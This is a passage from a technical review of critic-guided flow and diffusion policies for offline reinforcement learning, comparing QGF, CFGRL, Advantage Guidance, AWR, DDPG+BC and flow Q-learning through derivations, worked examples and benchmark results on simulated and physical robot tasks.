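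The drawback of line 3 is that an average can fall between clusters. In the first section's example, with recorded actions at −1 and +1, a sampler that started from 0.6 reached +1 in four steps. QGF's clean-action estimates along that unguided path are 0, 0.20, 0.62 and 1.00. Zhou and colleagues say that they compute their gradient without querying the critic on out-of-distribution inputs, but the first three of these estimates lie between the recorded actions. The claim is more likely to hold near the end of sampling, or when the cloned policy has a single cluster.

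An estimate between the clusters can still be useful, because the critic's slope there may point toward the better cluster. Suppose the critic rises linearly from 4 at −1 to 10 at +1, a slope of 3. A sampler that starts from −0.6 ends at −1 without guidance. With QGF, using w = 0.5 and four steps, it ends at 1.375. Guidance has switched the sampler to the better cluster but pushed the action well past the demonstrated value of +1.

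The overshoot comes from line 4. The full chain rule would multiply g by the Jacobian, the matrix describing how â changes with a_t. Once the noisy action is clearly heading for a tight cluster, a small move hardly changes where it ends up, so the Jacobian is close to zero and the guidance stops. QGF replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, so g keeps moving the action. The last step always lands on the clean-action estimate plus δ·w·g, which in this example is 1 + 0.375. With ten steps, δ·w·g would be 0.15 at the last step.

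Dropping the Jacobian avoids differentiating through the clone, which matters when the clone has hundreds of millions of parameters. Zhou and colleagues also found that the Jacobian made the gradient's direction more sensitive to small perturbations of the noisy action, and that QGF's gradient was the least sensitive of those they tested. They call this low variance, although a rule that always returned the same vector would score perfectly on this measure. More convincingly, QGF produced actions with higher critic values than the version with the Jacobian did, and it usually had a higher success rate.

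Regularising the Jacobian to stay close to the identity worked about as well as dropping it, as did keeping its rotation and discarding its scaling. The second result suggests that the scaling causes most of the harm. This fits the account above, in which the scaling removes guidance near a cluster.

Another variant, QGF-chain, ran all of the clone's sampling steps, took the critic's gradient at the finished action and also left out the Jacobian. It did worse than the crude one-step estimate. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the finished action already belonging to one cluster, where the gradient gives little information about whether another cluster would be better. The one-step estimate is an average, which leaves more room to switch clusters.

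### The guidance strength is not 1/β

Zhou and colleagues derive QGF from the tilted policy and write its strength as 1/β. But their derivation adds the critic's gradient to a score, while line 5 adds it to a velocity. Converting a score correction to a velocity correction requires multiplying it by (1 − t)/t, as shown in the first section, and QGF omits this factor. Because the factor approaches zero late in sampling, QGF's correction is too large there.

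The one-state example shows the effect exactly. (This is again a calculation by hand, not a published result.) The clone is a standard normal distribution, the critic's slope is 1 everywhere, and the tilted policy shifts the mean action by 1/β. Write c = (1 − t)² + t² for the variance of the noisy actions. The clone's own velocity is (2t − 1)·a_t/c, which multiplies any displacement made at time t by 1/√c by the end of sampling. The total shift is therefore the integral over t of the added velocity divided by √c. For QGF the added velocity is 1/β, and the shift is

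(1/β)·∫ dt/√c = √2·asinh(1)/β ≈ 1.25/β

| Rule, with strength 1/β | Velocity added at time t | Shift in the mean action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact guidance | (1 − t)/(β·c) | 1/β |
| QGF with the Jacobian | t/(β·c) | 1/β |
| QGF | 1/β | 1.25/β |
| Backpropagation through all steps | 1/(β·√c) | 1.57/β |

This critic has the same slope everywhere, so taking the gradient at the noisy action gives the same result as QGF. Adding the Jacobian gives the right total push, but only by coincidence, because it applies most of the push late while exact guidance applies most of it early. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy has a true value of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for QGF and 0.42 for backpropagation. These are the limits for very small steps. With ten Euler steps, QGF's shift is about 1.17/β.

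The factor of 1.25 depends on how spread out the clone's actions are. If the clone's standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, the tilted policy shifts the mean by only 0.01/β, because actions far from the mean are so improbable. QGF shifts it by 0.31/β, about 31 times as far. QGF therefore moves a clone with a narrow action distribution much further than a KL penalty with the same β would allow. Because the factor varies, there is no fixed rule for converting w to 1/β.

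### Results on simulated robot arms

Zhou and colleagues tested these methods on 20 OGBench tasks in four environments. Every method used the same flow clone and IQL critic, and only RobustQ added another network. In the Cube environments, a robot arm rearranges three or four cubes. In Puzzle-4x4, it presses buttons to solve a light puzzle, and in Scene, it handles objects such as a drawer and a window. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten seeds and the five tasks in each environment.

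| Gradient | Cube-Triple | Cube-Quadruple | Puzzle-4x4 | Scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the finished action (GradStep) | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |
| Through all sampling steps | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| From a critic trained on noisy actions (RobustQ) | 37.1 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 85.9 | 42.3 |
| At the noisy action (QFQL) | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| At the one-step estimate, with Jacobian | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
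| At the one-step estimate (QGF) | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |

QGF has the highest average, but its advantage comes from Cube-Triple and Puzzle-4x4. The version with the Jacobian does slightly better on Cube-Quadruple, where every method fails most of the tasks, and the two are level on Scene. On Puzzle-4x4, RobustQ comes closest to QGF, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The noisy-action gradient, which should be the least reliable in theory, beat full backpropagation on average. It also produced the highest critic values of all the gradient methods, because its actions exploited the critic's errors.

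The comparison depends on tuning as well as the gradients. Zhou and colleagues chose a guidance strength for each method in each environment by testing on two of the five tasks, then reported results on all five. RobustQ's strengths were between 0.10 and 0.12, and 0.12 was the largest value they listed for the other guidance methods. A higher limit might have helped RobustQ, since averaging over clean actions flattens the critic's slope.

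In a second experiment, a single policy had to reach whichever goal it was given, across 25 tasks in five environments: Cube-Triple and Cube-Quadruple again, a version with eight cubes, and two larger puzzles. The critics were trained as in IQL, but on chunks of 25 actions. QGF was the best of the four gradient methods on four of the five environments, again with ten seeds.

The exception was Puzzle-4x5, where QFQL beat QGF. Zhou and colleagues call this the easiest of the five environments and conclude that QGF's advantage grows with difficulty. But Puzzle-4x5 also had the smallest dataset, with 3 million transitions compared with 100 million or a billion for the others. With only one such environment, we can't tell whether its lower difficulty or its smaller dataset was responsible.

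Dropping the Jacobian may also help less when online training can correct the critic's errors. In a preliminary test on Puzzle-4x4 with eight seeds, where training continued online after the offline phase, QGF learned much faster than the version with the Jacobian, but that version eventually matched or slightly passed it.

### Applications to large robot models

By the middle of 2026, other groups were applying the same update to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. In *Guided Action Flow*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a critic with 2.7 million parameters to guide SmolVLA, which has 450 million. They first trained SmolVLA on human demonstrations and froze it, then ran it 40 times on each task and used the successes and failures to train a separate IQL critic for that task.

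Their update adds one safeguard to QGF's by limiting the gradient's length to 1 before multiplying it by 0.5. On six tabletop tasks with a physical robot, the success rate rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, with 240 episodes for each policy. The largest gain was on a parcel-sorting task, from 57.5% to 92.5%. On three of the tasks, tested under altered lighting or with an extra object on the table, the success rate rose from 34.2% to 49.2%.

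Yang and colleagues also ran a control that few other studies include, in which they kept the length of every correction but randomized its direction. On three tasks, the critic's direction raised success by 25.0 points, whereas random directions lowered it by 13.3. The critic also needed information about the scene. When they trained it without camera images, guidance lowered success by 21.3 points on two tasks, even though SmolVLA still received the images.

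However, the corrections were surprisingly small. On the three tasks where Yang and colleagues measured them, the median change to an action was between 2.7% and 4.5% of the typical distance between two actions sampled from SmolVLA in the same situation. Small changes in a consistent direction can add up over an episode, as in the earlier walker example. It is harder to explain why random changes of a similar size would lower performance by 13 points. Differences between test sessions may have contributed to both results.

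A second group, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), had less success with QGF. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* compares it with their own method, AGF, which returns to backpropagation through the sampler but does it during training. AGF follows the critic's gradient back through all the remaining sampling steps, averaging the Jacobian over several slightly perturbed actions to smooth it, and trains a small network to predict the result. On the robot, this network replaces the critic, so the program needs no backward passes.

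QGF and AGF performed about equally in simulation. On 40 LIBERO tasks with SmolVLA, success averaged 67.9% without guidance, 70.8% with QGF and 71.5% with AGF, and the difference between QGF and AGF was not statistically significant. Keeping the Jacobian in the one-step gradient gave only 68.5%, so a group with a competing method also found that dropping the Jacobian helped. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, each of these gradients improved a different model by only two or three points.

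Success rates diverged on a physical robot that had to put a ball on a plate or in a box. Over 75 episodes, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time without guidance, 68.0% with QGF and 84.0% with AGF. Kim and colleagues had chosen each method's guidance strength in simulation and did not adjust it on the robot. The results show that QGF's strength transferred badly, but QGF might have worked with a better one. Yang and colleagues' gains came from essentially the same update, with a different robot, model and critic.

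AGF's guidance steps were about three times as fast as QGF's on the robot, but this saved little time overall. They added 11 milliseconds per action chunk instead of 31, while generating the chunk itself took about 640 milliseconds.

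## Guiding the sampler with an advantage-conditioned policy

QGF and related methods follow the critic's gradient, which critic training never fits directly. Classifier-free guidance doesn't need this gradient because it compares two outputs of the policy network. The technique comes from image generation, where a model learns to produce images with and without a text prompt, and the sampler then exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. CFGRL (Frans et al.) applies it to reinforcement learning by replacing the text prompt with a label that marks an action as good or bad.

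### How CFGRL trains and samples

CFGRL starts from a dataset and a finished critic, which comes from IQL in the experiments. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a recorded pair (s, a). Label it good if Q(s, a) − V(s) is at least zero, and bad otherwise.
2. With probability 0.1, replace the label with a blank.
3. Mix the action with noise and train the velocity network v(a_t, t, s, label) on the usual flow-matching loss.

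With the blank label, the network imitates all the recorded actions, so it is an ordinary clone. With the label "good", it imitates only the good ones. To act, the sampler starts from noise and takes 16 Euler steps with

velocity = (1 − w)·v(blank) + w·v(good)

When the guidance weight w is 0, the sampler follows the behaviour-cloned policy. At w = 1 it does filtered cloning, which copies only the good actions. Above 1, it moves further from the cloned policy than filtered cloning does, in the same direction.

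"Good" is a stricter standard here than "above average" because the experiments train V as an expectile with τ = 0.9. If the values of the recorded actions in a state were normally distributed, only about a fifth of them would reach V.

### Deriving the rule from Bayes' rule

Let P(good | s, a) be the probability that action a gets the good label. Bayes' rule gives the policy that imitates good actions as

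π(a | s, good) = μ(a | s)·P(good | s, a) / P(good | s)

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the action. The denominator doesn't depend on a, so it drops out:

∇ log P(good | s, a) = ∇ log π(a | s, good) − ∇ log μ(a | s)

The left side is the gradient of a classifier that recognises good actions. The right side needs no classifier, only the scores of two cloned policies, which explains the name of the technique. Adding w times this difference to the clone's score gives

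(1 − w)·∇ log μ(a | s) + w·∇ log π(a | s, good)

which is the score of a policy proportional to μ(a | s)·P(good | s, a)^w. The label probability takes the place of f(A) in the improvement theorem from the section on targets. If it were proportional to exp(A), w would be exactly 1/β.

The same weights work for velocities. Converting a score to a velocity multiplies it by (1 − t)/t and adds a_t/t, and because the two weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of the added terms is still a_t/t. CFGRL's guidance therefore includes the factor (1 − t)/t. QGF omits this factor, which makes its correction too large late in sampling.

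CFGRL uses the critic only to label recorded actions. It never evaluates the critic on noisy actions or actions missing from the dataset, and it never differentiates the critic. Exaggerated values do no harm unless they change a label. If an action's advantage is +1 but the critic estimates +100, the label is the same, whereas an exponential weight would let that action dominate the policy. However, CFGRL can't distinguish a slightly good action from an excellent one.

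Frans and colleagues also tried separate networks for the blank and good labels. A single shared network generally performed and extrapolated better. They attribute this to the shared internal representation.

### Why w should make no difference, but does

With a yes/no label, P(good | s, a) is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a positive power w doesn't change it. The tilted policy is therefore the cloned policy restricted to good actions for every w above zero. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that varying w still improved performance in practice. They add that the target would depend on w if the label were graded.

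The explanation lies in the noisy stages of sampling. As the previous section showed, the exact correction for a noisy action is the gradient of the logarithm of an average, taken over the clean actions that could have produced it. For this target, the exact correction is

∇ log E[ P(good | s, a)^w | a_t ]

whereas classifier-free guidance applies

w·∇ log E[ P(good | s, a) | a_t ]

The two agree at w = 1. For a yes/no label, the exact expression stays the same as w increases above 1, so at w = 3 the sampler applies three times the correct push at every noisy stage.

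In the one-state example, the clone is a standard normal distribution, and the advantage of action a under the straight-line critic is a. Suppose first that the label probability could be proportional to exp(a), which is an idealisation because no real probability can grow without limit. The policy for good actions is then a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. At every noise level, its score differs from the clone's by an amount that doesn't depend on the action, so the two expressions above coincide and the sampler produces exactly the tilted policy, a normal distribution with mean w.

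Now an action is labelled good when a ≥ 0. The target at every positive w is the right half of the normal distribution, with an average action of 0.80. The table's figures, again calculated by hand, show what the sampler produces instead, assuming perfectly trained networks and very small steps.

| w | Average action in the target | Average action from the sampler | Predicted value | True value |
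|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 1.22 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.94 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 0.78 |

A noisy action near zero could still end on either side of the threshold, so the correction there is large, and w multiplies it. The correction fades once the noisy action will clearly end up positive, but nothing reverses the shift it has already caused. Larger values of w therefore push the sampled actions further right, into a region where the critic overestimates their value. The clone produces an action above 2.82 only about once in 400 draws.

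A badly chosen w still does less harm here with the yes/no label than with the exponential label. At w = 10, the exponential label would give an average action of 10 and a true value of about −15.

### What the guided sampler draws from

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) open *What does guidance do?* with almost the same puzzle. Their data consist of two classes that don't overlap, so the tilted distribution for one class is the same at every guidance strength. Yet the samples move toward the edge of that class as the strength grows. They prove that, for two separate intervals, strong guidance places nearly all samples close to the end furthest from the other class, even though the label contains no information about position within the class.

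For a policy, guidance therefore favours the good actions that least resemble the bad ones, and these may not be the best. In the one-state example, moving away from the threshold helps at first because the true value keeps rising up to a = 2. But suppose a car must stop just short of a line, and nearly all the poor attempts in the data overshoot it. The best stops are then right beside the worst ones, so strong guidance would make the car stop much too early.

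Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that the outcome also depends on the sampler. In their simplest counterexample, the unconditional and conditional distributions are normal with the same mean and variances of 2 and 1. At w = 3, the tilted distribution has variance 0.5, but the deterministic sampler produces 0.25 and the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces 0.39. The two samplers would give identical results without guidance but differ with it, so a value of w tuned for one may not suit the other. They also prove that, in the limit of small steps, the noisy sampler is equivalent to alternating between ordinary sampling from the conditional distribution and a step that sharpens it.

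An exact formula exists for the deterministic sampler, the kind that CFGRL uses. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, prove that it draws from the tilted distribution multiplied by

exp( −½·w·(w − 1)·D(a) )

where D(a) adds up the squared difference between the two scores along the path that ends at a, weighted by the rate at which noise enters. The factor equals 1 at w = 0 and w = 1. It also has no effect when the difference between the scores is the same everywhere, because D is then the same for every action and disappears on normalising. The exponential label meets this condition. With the a ≥ 0 label, the paths that end just above the threshold run through the region where the scores disagree most, so for w above 1 the formula takes probability away from those actions and gives it to larger ones.

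All of these departures can occur without any training error. When the learned scores do have errors, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, however small the average error, there are cases in which a large enough w sends nearly all samples outside the region that contains data. With perfect scores and strong guidance, the path swings out past the edge of the data while the sample is still noisy, and the scores then bring it back. Training puts little weight on the places the path passes through, because noisy samples rarely fall there. A network can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong where accurate scores are needed to bring the sample back. For a policy, the result would be an out-of-distribution action, even though the critic was never evaluated on one.

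A poorly trained blank label can cause a similar overshoot. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact guided distribution for a case where the conditional model has several clusters but the unconditional model has blurred them into one. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by w, then shifts probability toward the sample that starts from zero noise. With clusters at −3 and 3 and an unconditional model centred on zero, all with a standard deviation of 1, the median right-hand sample at w = 3 is about 8.1.

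They argue that this describes image generators better than the textbook account, in which the unconditional model fits everything well. Their argument could also apply to CFGRL, since only a tenth of the training examples carry the blank label, but nobody seems to have measured how well its unconditional model fits.

Even with true advantages and perfect networks, the improvement theorem therefore applies to CFGRL's sampler only at w = 0 and w = 1. CFGRL is most useful at larger w, where the support for using a yes/no label comes from experiments.

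### Results against other ways of extracting a policy

Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with other extraction methods on nine OGBench tasks and eight Robomimic tasks, using the same IQL critic for every method. The two main competitors are advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which clones the data with more weight on better actions, and flow Q-learning (FQL), which trains a one-step policy to maximise value while keeping it close to a flow policy cloned from the data. The table gives OGBench success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over four seeds.

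| Task | AWR, Gaussian | AWR, diffusion | FQL | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Large | 41.7 ± 43.3 | 98.3 ± 2.9 | 98.3 ± 2.9 | 75.0 ± 43.3 |
| PointMaze-Teleport | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 35.0 ± 15.9 | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 49.2 ± 15.9 |
| AntMaze-Large | 45.0 ± 27.3 | 15.0 ± 8.3 | 19.2 ± 29.4 | 45.0 ± 23.4 |
| AntMaze-Teleport | 10.0 ± 7.5 | 5.0 ± 5.5 | 37.5 ± 8.6 | 19.2 ± 6.0 |
| HumanoidMaze-Large | 5.8 ± 4.3 | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 8.3 ± 2.9 |
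| AntSoccer-Arena | 8.3 ± 5.0 | 14.2 ± 4.9 | 31.7 ± 7.6 | 41.7 ± 6.9 |
| Cube-Single | 40.0 ± 19.3 | 40.0 ± 17.8 | 56.7 ± 14.7 | 45.8 ± 23.7 |
| Scene | 39.2 ± 12.6 | 35.8 ± 9.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.2 ± 11.1 |
| Puzzle-3x3 | 1.7 ± 1.7 | 5.8 ± 2.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.5 ± 1.4 |

CFGRL has the best average, at 36.8%, compared with 27.8% for diffusion AWR and 27.1% for FQL. But it wins only four of the nine tasks, ties one and loses four. Several of these comparisons are also uncertain because results vary widely between runs. On PointMaze-Large, for example, the mean is 75.0 and the standard deviation is 43.3, which is what three perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

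The results are stronger on Robomimic, where CFGRL had the highest success rate on seven of the eight tasks and tied on the other, though Frans and colleagues tested only AWR and FQL with diffusion or flow policies there. On one set of demonstrations for fitting a square nut onto a peg, CFGRL succeeded 50.0 ± 7.2% of the time, against 15.6 ± 5.7% for diffusion AWR and 4.4 ± 4.2% for FQL. On the two transport tasks, the gains were only one or two points and no method exceeded 7%.

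In the CFGRL experiments, w was chosen for each task from five values between 1 and 3, and the other methods' settings were chosen from similar lists. Changing w needs no retraining, so the CFGRL search took much less compute. Since the list includes w = 1, which adds no guidance beyond the conditioning, the results don't show how much of the gain came from guidance and how much from filtering the data.

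### Reaching goals without a critic

CFGRL can also do without a critic when the task is to reach a given goal. The usual simple method is goal-conditioned cloning. It takes a recorded state and action, picks a state that came later in the same trajectory, and trains the policy to choose that action when given the later state as its goal. The label is now the goal, and Bayes' rule gives

π(a | s, g) = μ(a | s)·P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

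where P(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of being at the goal later on, if the behaviour policy carries on after action a. This probability is proportional to the behaviour policy's own Q function for a reward at the goal. Goal-conditioned cloning therefore already produces a tilted policy, at w = 1, and guidance can raise the tilt without anybody training Q.

Suppose two actions are equally common, and one leads to the goal 10% of the time and the other 30%. Goal-conditioned cloning picks the better action 75% of the time, because it copies the proportions among the successful attempts. The tilted policy at w = 3 cubes the two probabilities, which makes their ratio 27 to 1, so it would pick the better action 96% of the time.

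The improvement theorem compares the tilted policy only with the clone that has no goal, so it doesn't guarantee that w = 3 beats w = 1.

Frans and colleagues used w = 3 throughout their main comparison, which covered 17 OGBench tasks where the policy receives the state directly (eight seeds) and seven where it receives images (four seeds). The figures below are average success rates in per cent, calculated from their task-by-task results. The first column of results is for flow policies trained by goal-conditioned cloning.

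| Tasks | Cloning, w = 1 | Guidance, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 with states | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| 7 with images | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| 17 with states, two-level policy | 27.9 | 40.6 |

On the 17 state-based tasks, guidance raised the average result on 13, lowered it on two and left two unchanged. Many of these changes were within a standard deviation. The clearest gain was on the largest point maze, where the result rose from 4 ± 2% to 30 ± 10%. With images, the result for moving a single cube rose from 13 ± 7% to 37 ± 9%.

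The method in the last row used two policies, one to propose an intermediate state and another to reach it, with guidance applied to both. On the medium humanoid maze, guidance raised success from 23 ± 4% to 64 ± 10%. The main exception was the large point maze, where guidance lowered success from 75 ± 6% to 57 ± 8%. On the two puzzles, success was between 0% and 2% with or without guidance.

This is some of the best evidence for guidance above w = 1. The comparison changes only w, uses the same w for every task, and involves no critic whose quality could affect the result. In a separate sweep over the 17 state-based tasks, success generally rose with w, though it sometimes fell past a certain point. However, Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL only in simulation.

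### Asking for a particular advantage

A natural extension is to condition on the size of the advantage instead of a yes/no label. Some earlier methods train a policy this way and ask for a high advantage when it runs. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, explain why adding ordinary classifier-free guidance to such a policy gives the wrong target. Let the label y be the advantage plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The guided target is then

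μ(a | s)·exp( −w·(y − A(s, a))² / (2σ²) )

up to normalisation. This favours actions whose advantage is close to y and penalises better ones as much as worse ones. Raising w makes the policy match y more closely, without pushing it toward higher advantages. Asking for a very large y doesn't solve the problem, because the network may never have seen such a label in training.

Their solution, contrastive guidance, subtracts a policy conditioned on a low advantage from one conditioned on a high advantage:

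clone's score + w·[ score given y₊ − score given y₋ ]

In the difference between the two log-likelihoods, the A² terms cancel and leave (y₊ − y₋)·A/σ² plus a constant. The target is therefore the ordinary tilted policy with

1/β = w·(y₊ − y₋)/σ²

Zhou and Levine note that this holds for finished actions and is an approximation for noisy ones. The approximation can be very rough. On OGBench, they use y₊ = 1, y₋ = −1 and σ = 0.1, with w = 1 for some tasks, and rescale advantages to a standard deviation of about 1 in each state. Advantages in the one-state example are already on that scale. With these settings, the formula gives 1/β = 200, so the tilted policy would shift the average action by 200, but with perfect networks the sampler shifts it by about 6. The nominal β is therefore a very poor guide to how far the policy moves, and w has to be tuned by experiment here too.

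### Networks that ignore the label

Conditioning can also fail because the network learns to ignore the advantage. Zhou and Levine measured this on 20 OGBench tasks. Replacing the correct advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training gradient. Changing the requested advantage from low to high changed the action less than half as much as drawing new noise did. One earlier method performed equally well whatever advantage they requested, and a transformer with more than twice as many parameters did no better.

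Training on the dataset only weakly encourages the network to use the advantage label. The dataset usually contains just one action per state, so the network is rarely trained on both better and worse actions for the same state. It can achieve most of the reduction in loss from the state alone.

The Advantage Guidance method makes two changes to training. It trains an unconditional clone and a second network that supplies only the correction due to the label. It also draws seven extra actions from the clone in each recorded state, scores them with the critic, and adds them to the second network's training data. Both changes made the policy respond more to the label and raised its success rate.

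Using the extra actions loses one benefit of CFGRL, which is that the critic only has to score recorded actions. The extra actions come from the behaviour-cloned policy, so most should be close to the data, but any critic error on them directly enters the policy's training labels.

Zhou and Levine tested the method on 20 OGBench tasks and six from OCBench, a newer benchmark whose datasets imitate near-expert human demonstrations. All the methods used flow policies and IQL critics trained in the same way. Zhou and Levine tuned each method with four seeds, then ran ten new ones. The table gives average success rates in per cent with 95% confidence intervals. The first four rows are from OGBench and the last three from OCBench.

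| Environment | Filtered cloning | CFGRL | QGF | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-Single | 75.7 ± 2.0 | 84.9 ± 2.7 | 98.2 ± 1.0 | 94.9 ± 1.2 |
| Cube-Double | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.7 | 5.5 ± 1.5 | 7.9 ± 2.0 |
| Scene | 89.9 ± 1.7 | 92.9 ± 1.7 | 69.0 ± 2.0 | 86.0 ± 2.0 |
| Puzzle-3x3 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 63.3 ± 3.5 | 79.3 ± 2.9 |
| Block-Single | 75.1 ± 5.5 | 77.9 ± 6.9 | 81.8 ± 5.2 | 95.9 ± 1.3 |
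| Block-Double | 55.4 ± 7.2 | 76.5 ± 3.6 | 50.2 ± 6.8 | 91.4 ± 1.3 |
| Chamber-Easy | 48.7 ± 3.5 | 61.8 ± 3.2 | 51.6 ± 2.8 | 73.3 ± 1.6 |

CFGRL looks weaker here than in its own paper. Over the 20 OGBench tasks, it averages 45.1%, behind FQL at 51.2%, QGF at 59.0% and Advantage Guidance at 67.0%. Levine is an author of both papers, so the comparison doesn't come from a rival group. But on the six demonstration-based tasks, CFGRL averages 69.4%, ahead of QGF at 56.2%.

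Filtered cloning is CFGRL at w = 1, so the first two columns give the comparison that Frans and colleagues left out. Raising w above 1 adds 3 points on Scene, 9 on Cube-Single and 21 on Block-Double. The Puzzle-3x3 entries are somewhat suspect because filtered cloning and CFGRL have identical scores and intervals on all five puzzle tasks, although Zhou and Levine list w = 3 for CFGRL there. Separate runs would be very unlikely to agree so exactly. The low score is still plausible, since Frans and colleagues also found that CFGRL scored close to zero on this puzzle.

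Zhou and Levine blame CFGRL's results on the yes/no label, which discards information about how good each action is. That can't be the whole explanation on Puzzle-3x3, where weighting recorded actions by their exact advantages scored only 2.3% and conditioning on those advantages scored 2.9%. The methods that did well there, including FQL and QGF, all used the critic to compare actions beyond the one recorded in each state. On Scene, however, CFGRL and filtered cloning use only recorded actions and beat Advantage Guidance, FQL and QGF. Perhaps the critic ranks new actions well on the puzzle and badly on Scene, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

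The benefit of contrastive guidance depended on the data. On OGBench, sampling the same trained networks with ordinary classifier-free guidance, or only conditioning them on a high advantage, worked about as well. Contrastive guidance was significantly better only on the demonstration-based tasks, where the training data are narrow and may not cover a high requested advantage. With a large enough N, best-of-N sampling from an ordinary behaviour-cloned policy slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on OGBench, but not on OCBench.

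According to Zhou and Levine, π*0.6, a large vision-language-action model for robots that Physical Intelligence described in November 2025, conditions on a yes/no advantage label like CFGRL's. Zhou and Levine's experiments are all in simulation, so they don't show whether a model of that size would ignore its label as the small networks did.

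## Training the policy toward high value instead of guiding it

The methods of the last three sections set the strength of steering when the policy acts, through N or w. The methods below train the policy so that its ordinary samples already have high value. Most of the resulting policies can run without the critic, but the strength of steering is usually set in the training loss, so changing it means retraining.

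### Reweighting the recorded actions

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is cloning with a weight on each recorded action. It minimises the average over the dataset of

−exp( A(s, a)/β )·log π(a | s)

For a flow policy, the same weight multiplies the squared error of the predicted velocity. The weighting has the same effect as cloning a dataset in which good actions occur more often. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is exactly the tilted policy. The network also learns the right velocities for noisy actions, so AWR needs no separate estimate of the intermediate energy.

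With limited data, AWR makes poor use of the critic. Park and colleagues point out that AWR can only produce recorded actions or blends of them. In the example of the robot arm that must pass a post, passing on the right has a value of 10 and passing on the left has a value of 4. At β = 6, AWR gives the right-hand demonstrations 73% of the weight. A flow policy would pass on the right 73% of the time, but a Gaussian policy would centre its actions at 0.46, between the post and the right-hand demonstrations.

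Large weights also waste data. A transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². In the one-state example, a dataset of 10,000 actions is equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted ones at β = 1, and only a few hundred at β = 0.5. Park and colleagues saw this effect on a small ant-maze dataset, where AWR with a strong tilt overfitted badly.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives every recorded action a positive weight, so it raises the probability of poor actions too. If each state has only one recorded action, a large enough network can memorise every action, and the weights then make no difference.

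The same limits protect AWR from the critic's worst errors. Reweighting a dataset cannot move the average action past the largest action in it, and the largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.85. Reweighting such a dataset therefore usually cannot move the average action to 4, where the exact tilt in the one-state example lost all its earlier gain.

### Following the critic's gradient during training

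The main alternative in 2024 was to change the policy's actions in whichever direction the critic's gradient pointed. Park and colleagues tested a version called DDPG+BC, which maximises the average over the dataset of

Q(s, m(s)) + α·log π(a | s)

where m(s) is the policy's mean action. The second term is the cloning penalty, and a larger α keeps the policy closer to the data. In the one-state example, with the policy's variance fixed at 1, the mean action becomes 1/α. At α = 0.25 it is 4, however few recorded actions lie out there.

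Across eight environments with two value-learning methods each, DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. Its advantage was largest where the data came from exploration rather than competent behaviour. On a simulated walker with an IQL critic, DDPG+BC scored 191, best-of-N 140 and AWR 99. The exception was a robot arm controlled from images, where AWR scored 23 and DDPG+BC 20. Park and colleagues concluded that practitioners should always prefer DDPG+BC, but their loss evaluates the critic at the policy's mean action. If the policy's actions form two clusters, the mean can be a bad action that lies between them.

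Diffusion-QL, the method of Wang and colleagues, evaluates the critic at sampled actions instead. Its loss is

cloning loss − ( η / average |Q| )·average of Q(s, a), with a sampled from the policy

The policy generates each action through a chain of sampling steps, so updating the network's weights requires backpropagating the gradient through all of them. The memory and time per update grow with the number of steps, and Wang and colleagues use a noise schedule designed for short chains. The critic also trains on the policy's actions, which requires running the sampler again for every next action a′.

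η sets the trade-off. Because the critic's term is divided by the average |Q|, multiplying every reward by ten has no effect, but adding a constant to the values does. Two actions worth 10 and 4 have an average |Q| of 7. Adding 93 to both values leaves the difference between them at 6 but raises the average to 100, so the critic's term counts for about a fourteenth as much.

Neither loss contains the KL penalty that defines the tilted policy. A cloning loss penalises a policy for giving recorded actions low probability, so it penalises unrecorded actions only through the probability they take from recorded ones. Suppose a policy trained by exact likelihood moves a share p of its probability to an action that never occurs in the data. The cloning loss rises by only −log(1 − p), whereas the divergence KL(π ‖ μ) would be infinite. If the critic's term has weight α and the action's estimated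 advantage is A, the best share is 1 − 1/(α·A) whenever α·A exceeds 1. At α·A = 2, the policy would choose the unrecorded action half the time. A real network is less able to make this shift, because training follows the critic's gradient and may never find such an action.

### Moving the clone's actions

Flow Q-learning (FQL) avoids backpropagation through sampling by using two networks. A flow policy learns by cloning alone, and a second network g turns noise into an action in one step. The second network minimises

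−Q(s, g(s, z)) + α·‖ g(s, z) − clone(s, z) ‖²

where both networks receive the same noise z. The clone runs all its steps to supply the target, but no gradient passes through it. At run time, FQL needs only one evaluation of g.

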